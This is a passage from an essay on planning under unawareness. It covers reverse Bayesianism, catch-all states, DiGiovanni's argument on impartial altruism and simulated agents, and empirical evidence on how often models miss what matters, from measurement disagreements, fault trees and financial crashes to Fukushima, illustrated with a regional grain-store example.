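Bayes' rule has no step for adding a new state to the list of possible ones. Someone using it eliminates some states and shares their probability among the others, and no evidence can raise a state's probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe the result as a universe that only shrinks, although people keep discovering possibilities they had never considered. Before Columbus sailed for India, he presumably thought about sinking, turning back, losing some ships and arriving,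 but he could not have included discovering a new continent.

Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). They count a planner as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her present decision without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware that their factories could warm the planet because they lacked the science. Someone choosing a career may be unaware of its effects on her health because she hasn't thought of them. Both omissions affect a decision in the same way, although a checklist or a conversation with a colleague can help only the person choosing a career.

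Their main example is a conservationist in Australia considering whether to release a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The two states in her table are that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Australians released such a moth in the 1920s and it eradicated the cactus, but some other species they introduced to control pests did serious damage.

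Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, compare unforeseen events with Knightian uncertainty, in which people do not know the probabilities. On the usual reading, people under Knightian uncertainty still know the possible states and what each option would lead to in each one, so they can use a rule such as maximin, but a planner cannot apply that rule to a state she has not imagined.

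Santoli and Siebenbrunner also try to prove that unimaginable events must occur. They assume that some event that occurs is so large that nobody can imagine a larger one, and that for every event that occurs, a larger one also occurs. It follows that an event nobody can imagine occurs. The logic is valid, but the second assumption requires an endless series of larger events, and anyone who thinks there is a largest disaster can reject it. The long record of past surprises is a better reason to expect more of them.

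### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø start one step before Savage, by constructing the states from the options and their possible results. A state specifies what each option would lead to. If the region can stay lean or build the store, and each choice can lead to enough food or famine, there are four states, which match those in the grain-store example. People have enough food either way (ordinary years), only with the store (crop failure), only with the lean system (backfire), or with neither (hopeless catastrophe).

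A discovery can enlarge this set of states in two ways. If the planner learns of a third possible result, such as mass poisoning, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new. If she instead learns of a third option, such as a contract to buy grain from a neighbour, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each of the four old states splits in two according to whether the contract would prevent famine.

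Their rule for changing beliefs after such a discovery is called reverse Bayesianism. The new states take probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If P is the planner's probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability after it, then for any two old states A and B

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When she learns of a new option, the rule applies to the total probability of the pieces into which each old state has split.

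Suppose a planner thinks the next failed harvest will be caused by either drought, with probability 0.6, or flood, with probability 0.4. She then hears of a new wheat disease and gives it a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between drought and flood in the old proportions, so drought gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and flood gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If she later learns that the disease cannot attack her wheat, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, because adding a state in this way is the reverse of using Bayes' rule to rule one out.

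Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preference. One condition is that if two options have the same results in every new state, the planner should rank them as she did before the discovery. Suppose one bet pays 40 units if drought is the cause and another pays 60 if flood is, and she is indifferent between them because each is worth 24 units to her. Neither pays anything if the cause is disease, so she should still be indifferent after learning that disease is a possible cause. This requires drought to remain one and a half times as likely as flood. At probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, both bets are worth 21.6 units. The condition resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on states in which they have the same result.

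The rule did not supply the 0.1. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not determine the probability of a new event, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but this probability is the number the region's planners need most. If they have considered only ordinary years and then think of crop failure, they have just one old state, so the rule has no ratio to preserve. Their choice depends on whether they give the new state a probability above 1 in 401.

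Some discoveries also show that something once thought possible never was. Karni later extended the theory with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) so that a discovery can eliminate old states as well as add new ones.

### Discoveries that should change the ratios

The philosopher Richard Bradley has defended reverse Bayesianism as a general rule for beliefs. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, tests his version with two puzzles. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins of this type show Stonehenge instead.

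| Puzzle | Before the discovery | After the new possibility gets 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin toss | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The numbers in the last column are only illustrative, but most people would find the pattern sensible. In the shower puzzle, the new suspect's probability comes equally from the other two, so the singer is now more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. In the coin puzzle, Stonehenge's probability comes entirely from the lion, because a second design does not make a fair coin more likely to land tails.

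The two puzzles have the same formal structure. Before the discovery, "Bob" and "a tenant" were equivalent, as were "lion" and "tails". Reverse Bayesianism applied to every description would keep "a tenant" and "Bob" equally likely, leaving no probability for the other tenant. A restricted version could preserve only some of the ratios, but it would have to preserve the ratio of landlord to Bob in the shower puzzle and the ratio of heads to tails in the coin puzzle. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will give the right answer in both.

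The region could easily face the same problem. Suppose its planner gives drought and disease equal chances of causing the next crop failure, and wheat rust is the only disease she has heard of. She then learns of a second disease. She can't tell from the probabilities alone how to revise them, because that depends on where her figure for disease came from. If it came from records of all diseased harvests, whatever the cause, she should divide it between the two diseases, as with the coin. If it came from what she knew about rust, she should raise it, as with the singing tenant.

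Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples in which the new possibility changes the meaning of old evidence. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely, even relative to their being just good friends, because the lie has an innocent explanation. Similarly, the theory of relativity changed how likely physicists thought it was that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed.

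A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps. The party is first given its share of probability, with the old ratios intact, and the ratios then change as they would with ordinary evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, because no evidence arrives between the steps. They accept that the rule may be defensible in the limited setting for which Karni and Vierø designed it, but conclude that no general rule can identify which beliefs a discovery should leave unchanged. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead has a person first revise her set of possibilities and then extend her beliefs to cover it. He argues that Mahtani's puzzles concern the revision, which needs its own theory before anyone can state a rule for the extension.

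Mahtani doubts that people have no attitude at all towards a possibility they haven't considered. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant on your first visit to Bob's home if it looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had often stayed there and it had seemed to be a cosy flat for two. You had not consciously considered another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from attitudes you already held. On this view, some unforeseen events had something like a probability all along. Mahtani doesn't extend the claim to radically new concepts.

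de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, goes further and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth without amendment. A person who becomes aware of something learns to distinguish possibilities that she had previously lumped together. In Savage's terms, she had merged the unforeseen states with others, so they were never missing. If de Canson is right, a catch-all entry belongs in the standard theory, and unforeseen events need no special rule. Steele and Stefánsson object that the entry would misdescribe a planner to whom it has never occurred that her list might be incomplete. The dispute is unsettled. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to a new possibility.

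### Expecting a surprise without describing it

Rules for revising beliefs after a discovery are of little use to a planner who has to choose before it. She can sometimes predict that she will discover something, even though she cannot predict what. For example, people go to film festivals partly to find kinds of film they have never heard of, and they easily decide whether the trip is worth the fare.

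Steele and Stefánsson suggest that planners should expect surprises when a situation is new to them, or when it is more complicated than situations that have surprised them before. New technology often meets both conditions. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes have done this, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown.

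They represent such a choice with a decision table that is ordinary except for two features. Its listed events are deliberately coarse, because the planner expects each to contain details she has not thought of. It also has an extra entry, marked "??" and called a subjective catch-all, for what is on none of her lists. This entry stands for a broad class of events that she thinks she may later be able to describe, not for everything she has failed to imagine, which nobody could reason about.

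The entry lets a planner be cautious and still maximise expected utility. Suppose the region's planners are considering an untested wheat that would do 10 units better than the old one in every state they can list. They put the chance of a surprise at 2 per cent and think the new wheat would then do 600 units worse. Its expected advantage is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 600 = −2.2, so they keep the old wheat even though it is worse in every listed state. If the chance of a surprise were 1 per cent, the expected advantage would be 3.9 and they would plant the new wheat.

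In later work on the same question, Karni and Vierø (2014) show that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, she acts as though she assigned a probability to discovering unknown results and a utility to those results, even though she cannot describe them and they may not exist. The planners' refusal of the new wheat could be evidence of such beliefs. But we could not infer the probability from that refusal alone, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,200 units would also have made them refuse.

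The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend precaution as a supplement to expected utility. Steele and Stefánsson credit them with the argument about complexity: a person whose complicated decisions have often led to surprises has inductive grounds to expect more, even though she cannot list them in advance. Grant and Quiggin also developed more precise measures of complexity. Quiggin later proved that, in his framework, more risk-averse people gain more from becoming aware of possibilities they have missed.

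A precautionary rule could require the region to reject any crop whose effects it understands much less well than those of the alternatives, unless the crop's known advantage is large. The planners could then compare the remaining crops by expected utility without assigning 2 per cent or any other probability to a surprise. But the old wheat may also bring surprises, especially if the climate is changing. A rule that always counts unfamiliarity against an option could leave the region with a familiar crop that is about to fail. Steele and Stefánsson's table can at least include different surprises for different options, though it requires a probability and a value for each.

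### Falling back on past cases

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Stefania Minardi and Larry Samuelson offer a model of what people do after a surprise discredits their theories. In the model, as HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* describes it, a person judges how likely an outcome is by combining the probability that each of her theories gives it with how often it occurred in similar past cases. She relies more on the theories if they have a good record, and more on the cases if they closely resemble the present one. After a surprise, she may give the theories less weight and the cases more.

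A simplified version shows how this could change the region's plan. Suppose the planners' theories put crop failure at 1 in 1,000, but it happened in 2 of 50 periods that they consider comparable. If they give the past cases 1 per cent of the weight, the combined estimate is about 1 in 720 and they do not build the store. At 5 per cent, the estimate is about 1 in 340 and they build it. A surprise unrelated to food might therefore change their decision by making them trust their theories less.

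HEC Paris gives several examples of this reasoning. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, governments drew on the lessons of the Great Depression. After the attacks of September 2001, a columnist reassured investors by recalling how share prices had held up after Pearl Harbor and President Kennedy's assassination. In the model, people can differ in temperament as well as experience. In one example, three investors consider a new cancer treatment. John is impressed by his own careful calculations, Sarah is sceptical because she has seen many such projects fail, and Rachel has seen few but distrusts calculations about "fantastic new technologies".

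The weakness of reasoning from cases is that somebody must decide which cases are similar. Past cases can help a planner who no longer trusts her theory, but a poor analogy can mislead her as badly as a poor theory. SARS misled British officials in this way before Covid-19.

### Unawareness and the impartial altruist

An impartial altruist wants to do what is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. She therefore cares about the effects of her choices on the distant future, although she can imagine few of them in any detail. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we cannot compare strategies once we account for what we are unaware of.

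According to DiGiovanni's later summary, a person is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if she expects that an idealised version of herself, without her gaps in knowledge, would prefer it. But if she understands the consequences only coarsely, she has no grounds for expecting this idealised self to prefer either action, or to find them equally good. DiGiovanni thinks everyone's understanding of the far future is this coarse. The conclusion resembles Greaves's complex cluelessness, but DiGiovanni's argument for it rests on consequences that nobody has thought of.

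He represents the value of a strategy with a range because he sees no good reason to choose one number over many others. Suspending judgement in this way is different from being indifferent. If the altruist thought actions A and B were exactly equal in value, one extra unit for A would make it the better choice. But if she thinks the difference between them could be anything from −500 to +800, the extra unit only shifts the range to −499 to +801, so she still has no reason to prefer A.

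DiGiovanni disputes the idea that unknown effects cancel out, arguing that not knowing their direction is no reason to think they balance. Discovering a new consequence should also change our beliefs about the ones still undiscovered, which would upset any balance.

He does not claim that altruists should do nothing, since impartial grounds do not favour inaction either, and people have other reasons for acting. He also exempts everyday choices. We know roughly how eating a sandwich affects the body and have eaten many without harm, so we can be confident that the next one will not kill us through some effect we overlooked. The region's council is much closer to the sandwich case than to the altruist's. It cares about its own food supply over 50 years, it knows how granaries work, and it has at least some harvest records.

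Defenders of the best guess reply that the altruist should act as if she had precise probabilities. She doesn't have to write any down, only assume that she could arrive at a figure if she thought for long enough. They point out that nobody has a complete list of possibilities for any decision, so an argument from incomplete lists would also undermine the choices that DiGiovanni accepts. Skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for wars and elections even though they can't list everything that might happen, and some do better than others. People can also have good reasons they can't state, as when mathematicians correctly judge that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

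The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) had already argued, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, that using a range of probabilities can lead people to pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers the region's treasurer two bets in turn. The first pays 15 units if there is a drought and loses 10 if there isn't, and the second does the reverse. If she takes both, she gains 5 units whether or not there is a drought. If she thinks the chance of drought is anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, each bet looks good at some values in that range and bad at others, so the usual permissive rule lets her refuse both. If she held any single probability instead, at least one of the bets would be worth taking.

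DiGiovanni answers the comparison with forecasters by pointing out that they can check their figures against outcomes within a few years, while nobody has a record of correct forecasts about the far future. Elga's bets do not supply such a record either. They show that precise probabilities can keep a person's choices consistent, but consistent probabilities need not be accurate, as Binmore argued about Savage's theory. The appeal to forecasters does succeed against anyone who thinks that incomplete lists alone make comparison impossible. The remaining disagreement is about how much we can learn about one field from a record in another, and the problem facing the region's council does not depend much on the answer.

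### The Learning Trap simulations

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tested these positions with simulated agents. The essay was posted under that name in July 2026 as an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. According to dan.pandori, a human user chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

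The opening simulation has ten projects whose true values are unknown, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth exactly zero. An agent chooses once per step for 500 steps and receives a noisy report of how well its chosen project did. The essay compares four agents over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise Bayesian | Uses one set of probabilities and favours projects that look good | 661 |
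| Free-picker | Uses a range, and picks at random among options that no rival clearly beats | 670 |
| Random | Picks any project | Near 0 |
| Defaulter | Uses the same range, but takes the safe option unless a project looks good even in the worst case | 0 |

The gap between the free-picker and the precise Bayesian is too small to matter, and which one does better changes from one set of runs to another. The free-picker starts with eleven acceptable options, has fewer than two on average by step 100, and ends with one. The defaulter never tries a project in the 300 runs, so it never receives the reports that would narrow its range, which is the trap that the essay's title refers to.

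The defaulter's score was predictable without a computer. Its initial estimate for every project runs from −1.5 to +1.5, and its rule forbids any project whose worst case is below zero, so it rules out every project at the start. The free-picker's success is more informative, because it shows that a wide range of probabilities does little harm when an agent is willing to experiment and can see the results.

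In another simulation, the agents choose once between two actions and never learn the outcome. One action is as good as the other is bad, and the evidence favours neither. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess earned an average of 0.001 units, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions of this kind. This result also follows from the design, since the best guess is unrelated to the truth.

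The last model concerns an agent that can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step or try an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field is favourable, it pays 2 units per step. If not, the agent loses 50 units and returns to the familiar field a step later. Over *T* steps, exploring gains *T* units if it succeeds and loses 51 if it fails, so it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

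51 / (51 + *T*)

This is the same break-even formula as for the grain store. The threshold is 84 per cent for 10 steps, 34 per cent for 100 and 9 per cent for 500. An agent that can say only that the chance is between 15 and 90 per cent should explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better everywhere in that range. The essay concludes that even if single acts are incomparable, an altruist can sometimes compare policies, such as exploring and then adapting.

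DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a verdict, whereas in the model a single visit reveals everything important. Finally, nobody knows *T*. If it might be as low as 100, a 15 per cent chance is no longer enough, and the comparison is indeterminate again. In response, dan.pandori said the remaining disagreement was mostly empirical and concerned how little we know about long-term effects and how quickly we can learn.

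Toy models like these can show what follows from a rule in a stated environment, but not which environment an altruist or a food planner is in. The case for exploring also depends on the agent surviving its mistakes, as it does in the model, where a failed visit loses 50 units and everything continues as before. The region could safely build one small granary to find out whether the grain goes mouldy, but it would have to risk a famine to learn how well the lean system copes with a failed harvest.

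## How often the world falls outside the model, and whether that can be estimated

A region can study how often other people's models left out something that turned out to matter, rather than risk a famine to test its own plan. If such omissions almost never matter, a planner loses little by planning only for what she can model. If they matter often and at a steady rate, she can put that rate in her table. If they matter often but nobody can say how often, robust choices and general preparation look better.

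We cannot estimate how often the world falls outside a model from famous disasters alone, because nobody keeps a matching list of cases where a model left something out and no harm followed. A better starting point is a large set of predictions collected without regard to whether they failed.

### Scientific measurements that disagree

Scientists make a prediction of this kind whenever they publish a measurement with its uncertainty. A length of 10.0 ± 0.1 metres usually means the true length has about a 68 per cent chance of being within 0.1 metres of 10.0. Scientists calculate the 0.1, called the standard uncertainty, from a model of the experiment, so it covers only the sources of error they have allowed for. If two teams measure the same length and their results differ by much more than their uncertainties allow, at least one team has probably missed a source of error.

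The physicist David Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, counted how often this happens. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and exercises in which many laboratories tested the same sample. Scientists had measured each quantity at least five times. He compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

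*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *u*₁ and *u*₂ their standard uncertainties. If the uncertainties were right and errors followed the bell-shaped normal curve, *z* would be above 5 in about one pair in 1.8 million.

| Measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
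| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Laboratories testing the same sample | 35% | 12% |

Disagreements that should almost never occur turned up in 2 to 12 per cent of pairs. Scientists do not avoid them by taking more care over important quantities, since the constants did worse than most of physics. (There were only seven constants, and much of the excess came from Newton's constant of gravitation, which is notoriously hard to measure.)

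Bailey considered several innocent explanations for the extreme values. Journals' preference for striking results does not explain them, because journals would have to reject millions of sound studies to produce one false result this extreme, and the laboratories testing the same sample did not know what answer to expect. Leaving out results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields, so older work does not explain them either. If scientists understated every uncertainty by the same factor, the bell curve would be wider but would still have few extreme values.

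The causes that scientists did track down varied widely. For five years, nobody at the LEP collider in Geneva realised that leakage currents from local trains were affecting its magnets. In 1996 a German team's value for the gravitational constant was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a mistaken assumption about a piece of equipment. At an American standards laboratory, a ring that held samples in place had been slipping for 35 years and distorting measurements of radioactive decay. One laboratory reported 139,352 units of radioactivity in water that actually had about 31.

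Nobody could have listed these causes in advance, but large errors as a class follow a fairly regular pattern. The gaps fit a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more probable. Studies of software errors, power-grid failures and industrial accidents have found similar tails. This is good evidence that people can sometimes estimate how often something unlisted will go wrong without knowing what it will be. The figures may be too low, because laboratories that share a faulty method can agree and all be wrong.

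The best results came from six leading national laboratories comparing physical standards such as length and mass. Even with consistency this good, Bailey expects about one result in 1,000 to be off by more than five standard uncertainties, a thousand times the rate under a normal curve. The same laboratories did much worse at chemical tests, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

The shape of the curve could easily decide whether to build the grain store. Suppose the region's model treats harvests as normally distributed, with a ruinous harvest five standard deviations below the average. The chance of one is about 1 in 3.5 million each year, or 1 in 70,000 over 50 years, so the lean system is the better choice. Under a Student-t curve similar to the one that fitted the best national laboratories' measurements, the chance is roughly 1 in 3,700 each year, or 1 in 75 over 50 years, and the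 region should build the store. Harvests are not laboratory measurements, so neither figure is an estimate of the real risk. But the planner chose the curve by looking at ordinary harvests, which look almost the same under both curves.

### The branch marked "all other problems"

A planner who lists the causes of crop failure usually has to rely on her own judgement of how much the list leaves out, whereas scientists can check their measurements against other people's. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this kind of judgement with the example of a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Their full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

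*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same three psychologists on how people perceive risk, reports the results again. A group of 93 students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so these groups should have given that branch a higher estimate. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

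| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches missing | Share due to "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The students gave the last branch about a third of the share it should have received, and the mechanics gave it about half. Both groups spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. A short list can therefore make a planner underestimate both the total danger and the part she has not listed.

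However, the third column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records, and seeing the full tree may have led them to exaggerate minor causes. The experiment shows that people's estimate for the unlisted causes depends heavily on which causes are listed, but it does not give a factor for correcting that estimate. If the council puts all other causes of crop failure at 1 in 1,000, it should at least check whether the store would be worth building at 1 in 300, which it would be.

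Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. That trust is often reasonable, but it doesn't help a planner who drew the tree herself.

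Slovic and colleagues found related signs of overconfidence elsewhere. When people set limits they thought had a 98 per cent chance of containing a quantity's true value, that value fell outside them 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way, and each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the correct height. None of the seven ranges contained it, though one shared mistake could explain all the misses because the engineers were predicting the same embankment.

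Planners may be able to estimate the overall risk of failure, including from causes outside their model, by counting failures in similar cases. Engineers in 1980 seldom calculated the chance that a particular new dam would fail, but about 1 in 300 new dams failed while their reservoirs were first filling. That figure covers every cause of failure, including those that no engineer had listed. A planner can use such a count if she has enough similar cases and good reason to think hers is one of them.

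### Losses that the banks' models ruled out

By August 2007, a hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27 per cent of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained that it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if daily losses followed the normal curve. A five-standard-deviation loss would be expected on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and an eight-standard-deviation loss less than once in the history of the universe. The expected wait for a 25-standard-deviation loss is about 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the 100,000 years journalists had reported.

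When an event happens that should have been nearly impossible under a model, a wrong model is a simpler explanation than bad luck. Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about Long-Term Capital Management, a fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners blamed a "10 sigma" event. Suppose an analyst is almost certain that losses follow a normal curve and gives a heavy-tailed alternative only a one-in-a-million chance. A 10 sigma loss has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ under the normal curve and, say, 1 in 10,000 under the alternative. By Bayes' rule, once the loss has happened, the odds are about 13 trillion to one in favour of the alternative.

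Under some heavier-tailed curves, though not all, a loss of 25 standard deviations is no longer practically impossible. Under a Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, close to the one that fits the medical trials, it would come about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues thought that heavier tails would not make the bank's excuse plausible, because moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave the loss practically impossible.

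Several such days in a row would still be extremely unlikely if days were independent, but bad days in markets tend to come together. *Critical Market Crashes* lists the 14 largest falls of the Dow Jones index in the twentieth century, 9 of which lasted four days or more. The largest was in October 1987, when the index lost 30.7 per cent in four days, most of it on the last. The same paper fits an exponential curve to the daily losses. Even this curve, which has a heavier tail than the normal curve, gives that last day's fall of 22.6 per cent a chance of only about 1 in 4 quadrillion.

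A more radical remedy is to avoid choosing a curve. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) looks for the maximum probability of a one-day loss of 15 or 20 per cent, using 2,013 daily changes in the Dow Jones between 2015 and 2022. Their standard deviation was 1.187 percentage points. An older result, Cantelli's inequality, illustrates this kind of limit. It shows that for any curve with the same average and standard deviation, whatever its shape, the chance of a 15 per cent fall on a given day is at most about 1 in 160. This limit is too loose to guide most decisions, because it would allow a crash of that size more than once a year. It also assumes that the standard deviation will stay the same.

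That assumption is risky in finance. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, argue that when quantitative models in economics fail, it is almost always because people used methods unsuited to the kind of uncertainty they faced. Human behaviour is much less stable than physical systems, so more past data may not settle what people will do next. A bank with excellent data from calm markets could still estimate the next crash poorly.

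### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that killed about 20,000 people, according to *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems. The station's original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The operator, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002, but the water reached about 14 metres.

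Japanese guidance told planners to prepare for the "maximum probable tsunami". *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* explains that they compared the largest past tsunami with reliable data to the one that the largest scientifically possible earthquake would cause, then used whichever was higher at the coast. But an ancient tsunami could be left out because its records were poor, and scientists could be wrong about the largest possible earthquake. Submarine landslides and volcanoes also cause tsunamis, as the Storegga slide in the North Sea did long ago when it sent one onto the east coast of Scotland.

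Ordinary mistakes contributed to the failure. *Handling Uncertainty* cites specialists who found basic errors in the calculation for Fukushima that hardly any experienced tsunami engineer would have made. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering at Stanford, pointed out that the designers had also ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that produced waves similar to those of 2011. In 2008 TEPCO received a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site and asked for further study instead of building a higher wall.

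By then, at least, the large tsunami was known to be missing from the model. The old records would have justified taking it seriously much earlier. One or two such waves in the 1,100 years before the plant opened in 1971 suggest a chance of roughly 4 to 7 per cent that another would hit that coast during 40 years of operation. The estimate is crude, and a wave that devastates one part of a coast may be lower at another, but even a tenth of that chance would be large for a nuclear accident.

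### Black swans and selective memory

Paté-Cornell thinks Fukushima is typical. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), Stanford University's account of her research, reports her view that true black swans are extremely rare. These are events that people could not have imagined because they had known nothing like them, and she counts the arrival of the AIDS virus as one of the few examples. Most new hazards give warning signs that somebody could monitor. A "perfect storm" is a rare combination of events that have each happened before, and an analyst can estimate its probability by studying how those events depend on each other.

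This dependence can be easy to miss. Designers of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama provided five emergency cooling systems, but the control cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five systems. A planner who multiplied five small probabilities of failure would have reached a tiny, meaningless figure. Paté-Cornell recommends analyzing the whole system, including such dependence, when there are no reliable statistics on how often it fails.

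If she is right, many unmodelled events are known omissions, or are unforeseen only by the planner, who could learn of them from old records or another specialist. The inquiry into Britain's pandemic planning reached a similar conclusion about Covid-19. But after a disaster, investigators know which warnings to look for, whereas a planner in 1970 had records of many old catastrophes and no one to point out which would matter. To find out how many omissions planners could have identified beforehand, someone would have to count the equally serious warnings that came to nothing.

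People also remember failures selectively. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers over a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers carried more than three times as many articles about accidents. Readers' estimates of deaths closely matched the coverage. They overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated deaths from quieter ones, such as diabetes and stroke.

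The same bias affects stories about models. People still discuss the banks' models of 2007, but a model with the same flaw that was never tested by a crash attracts no attention. Nobody writes about the thousands of plans that rightly left out a nearby supernova, either. The famous cases show that a respected model can assign almost no probability to an event that then happens, but they can't be used to calculate how often this occurs, because nobody knows the total number of models. There may well be more flawed models than the remembered cases suggest, since most flaws in the treatment of rare events are never discovered.

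### How little a quiet record proves

The region's planners could avoid these biases by using their own records. Suppose they have gone 30 years without a ruined harvest. If the chance of one is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper limit on the yearly chance *p* of an event is the value at which the probability of *n* quiet years in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5 per cent. A higher *p* would make that run even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After thirty quiet years, the upper limit is therefore about 10 per cent a year.

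| Quiet years on record | Upper limit for each year | Upper limit for the next 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.25% (1 in 401) |

These figures are upper limits, not best estimates. A region with 30 quiet years may well have a yearly risk of one in a million, but 30 years are too few to show it. The region would need 60,000 years of records to bring the upper limit down to the store's break-even point, and people have been farming for only about 12,000. So its harvest record alone can never justify the lean system. The planners would also need an argument about what causes harvests to fail, as astronomers have for supernovae.

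Pooling the records of sixty similar regions, each with 1,000 quiet years, would give 60,000 years of evidence if harvests in different regions failed independently. Failures caused by local pests may be nearly independent, but a volcanic eruption that dims the Sun everywhere would affect all sixty regions at once, so their pooled records still give only 1,000 years of evidence about such eruptions.

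### Counting the causes seen only once

Records of smaller disruptions can reveal something about causes that nobody has listed. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method for this from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose the region has recorded 40 disruptions to its food supply, and 6 of them had a cause that appears only once in the record. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next disruption will have a new cause is

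*N*₁ / *N* = 6 / 40 = 15%

where *N* is the number of disruptions and *N*₁ the number whose cause occurred once.

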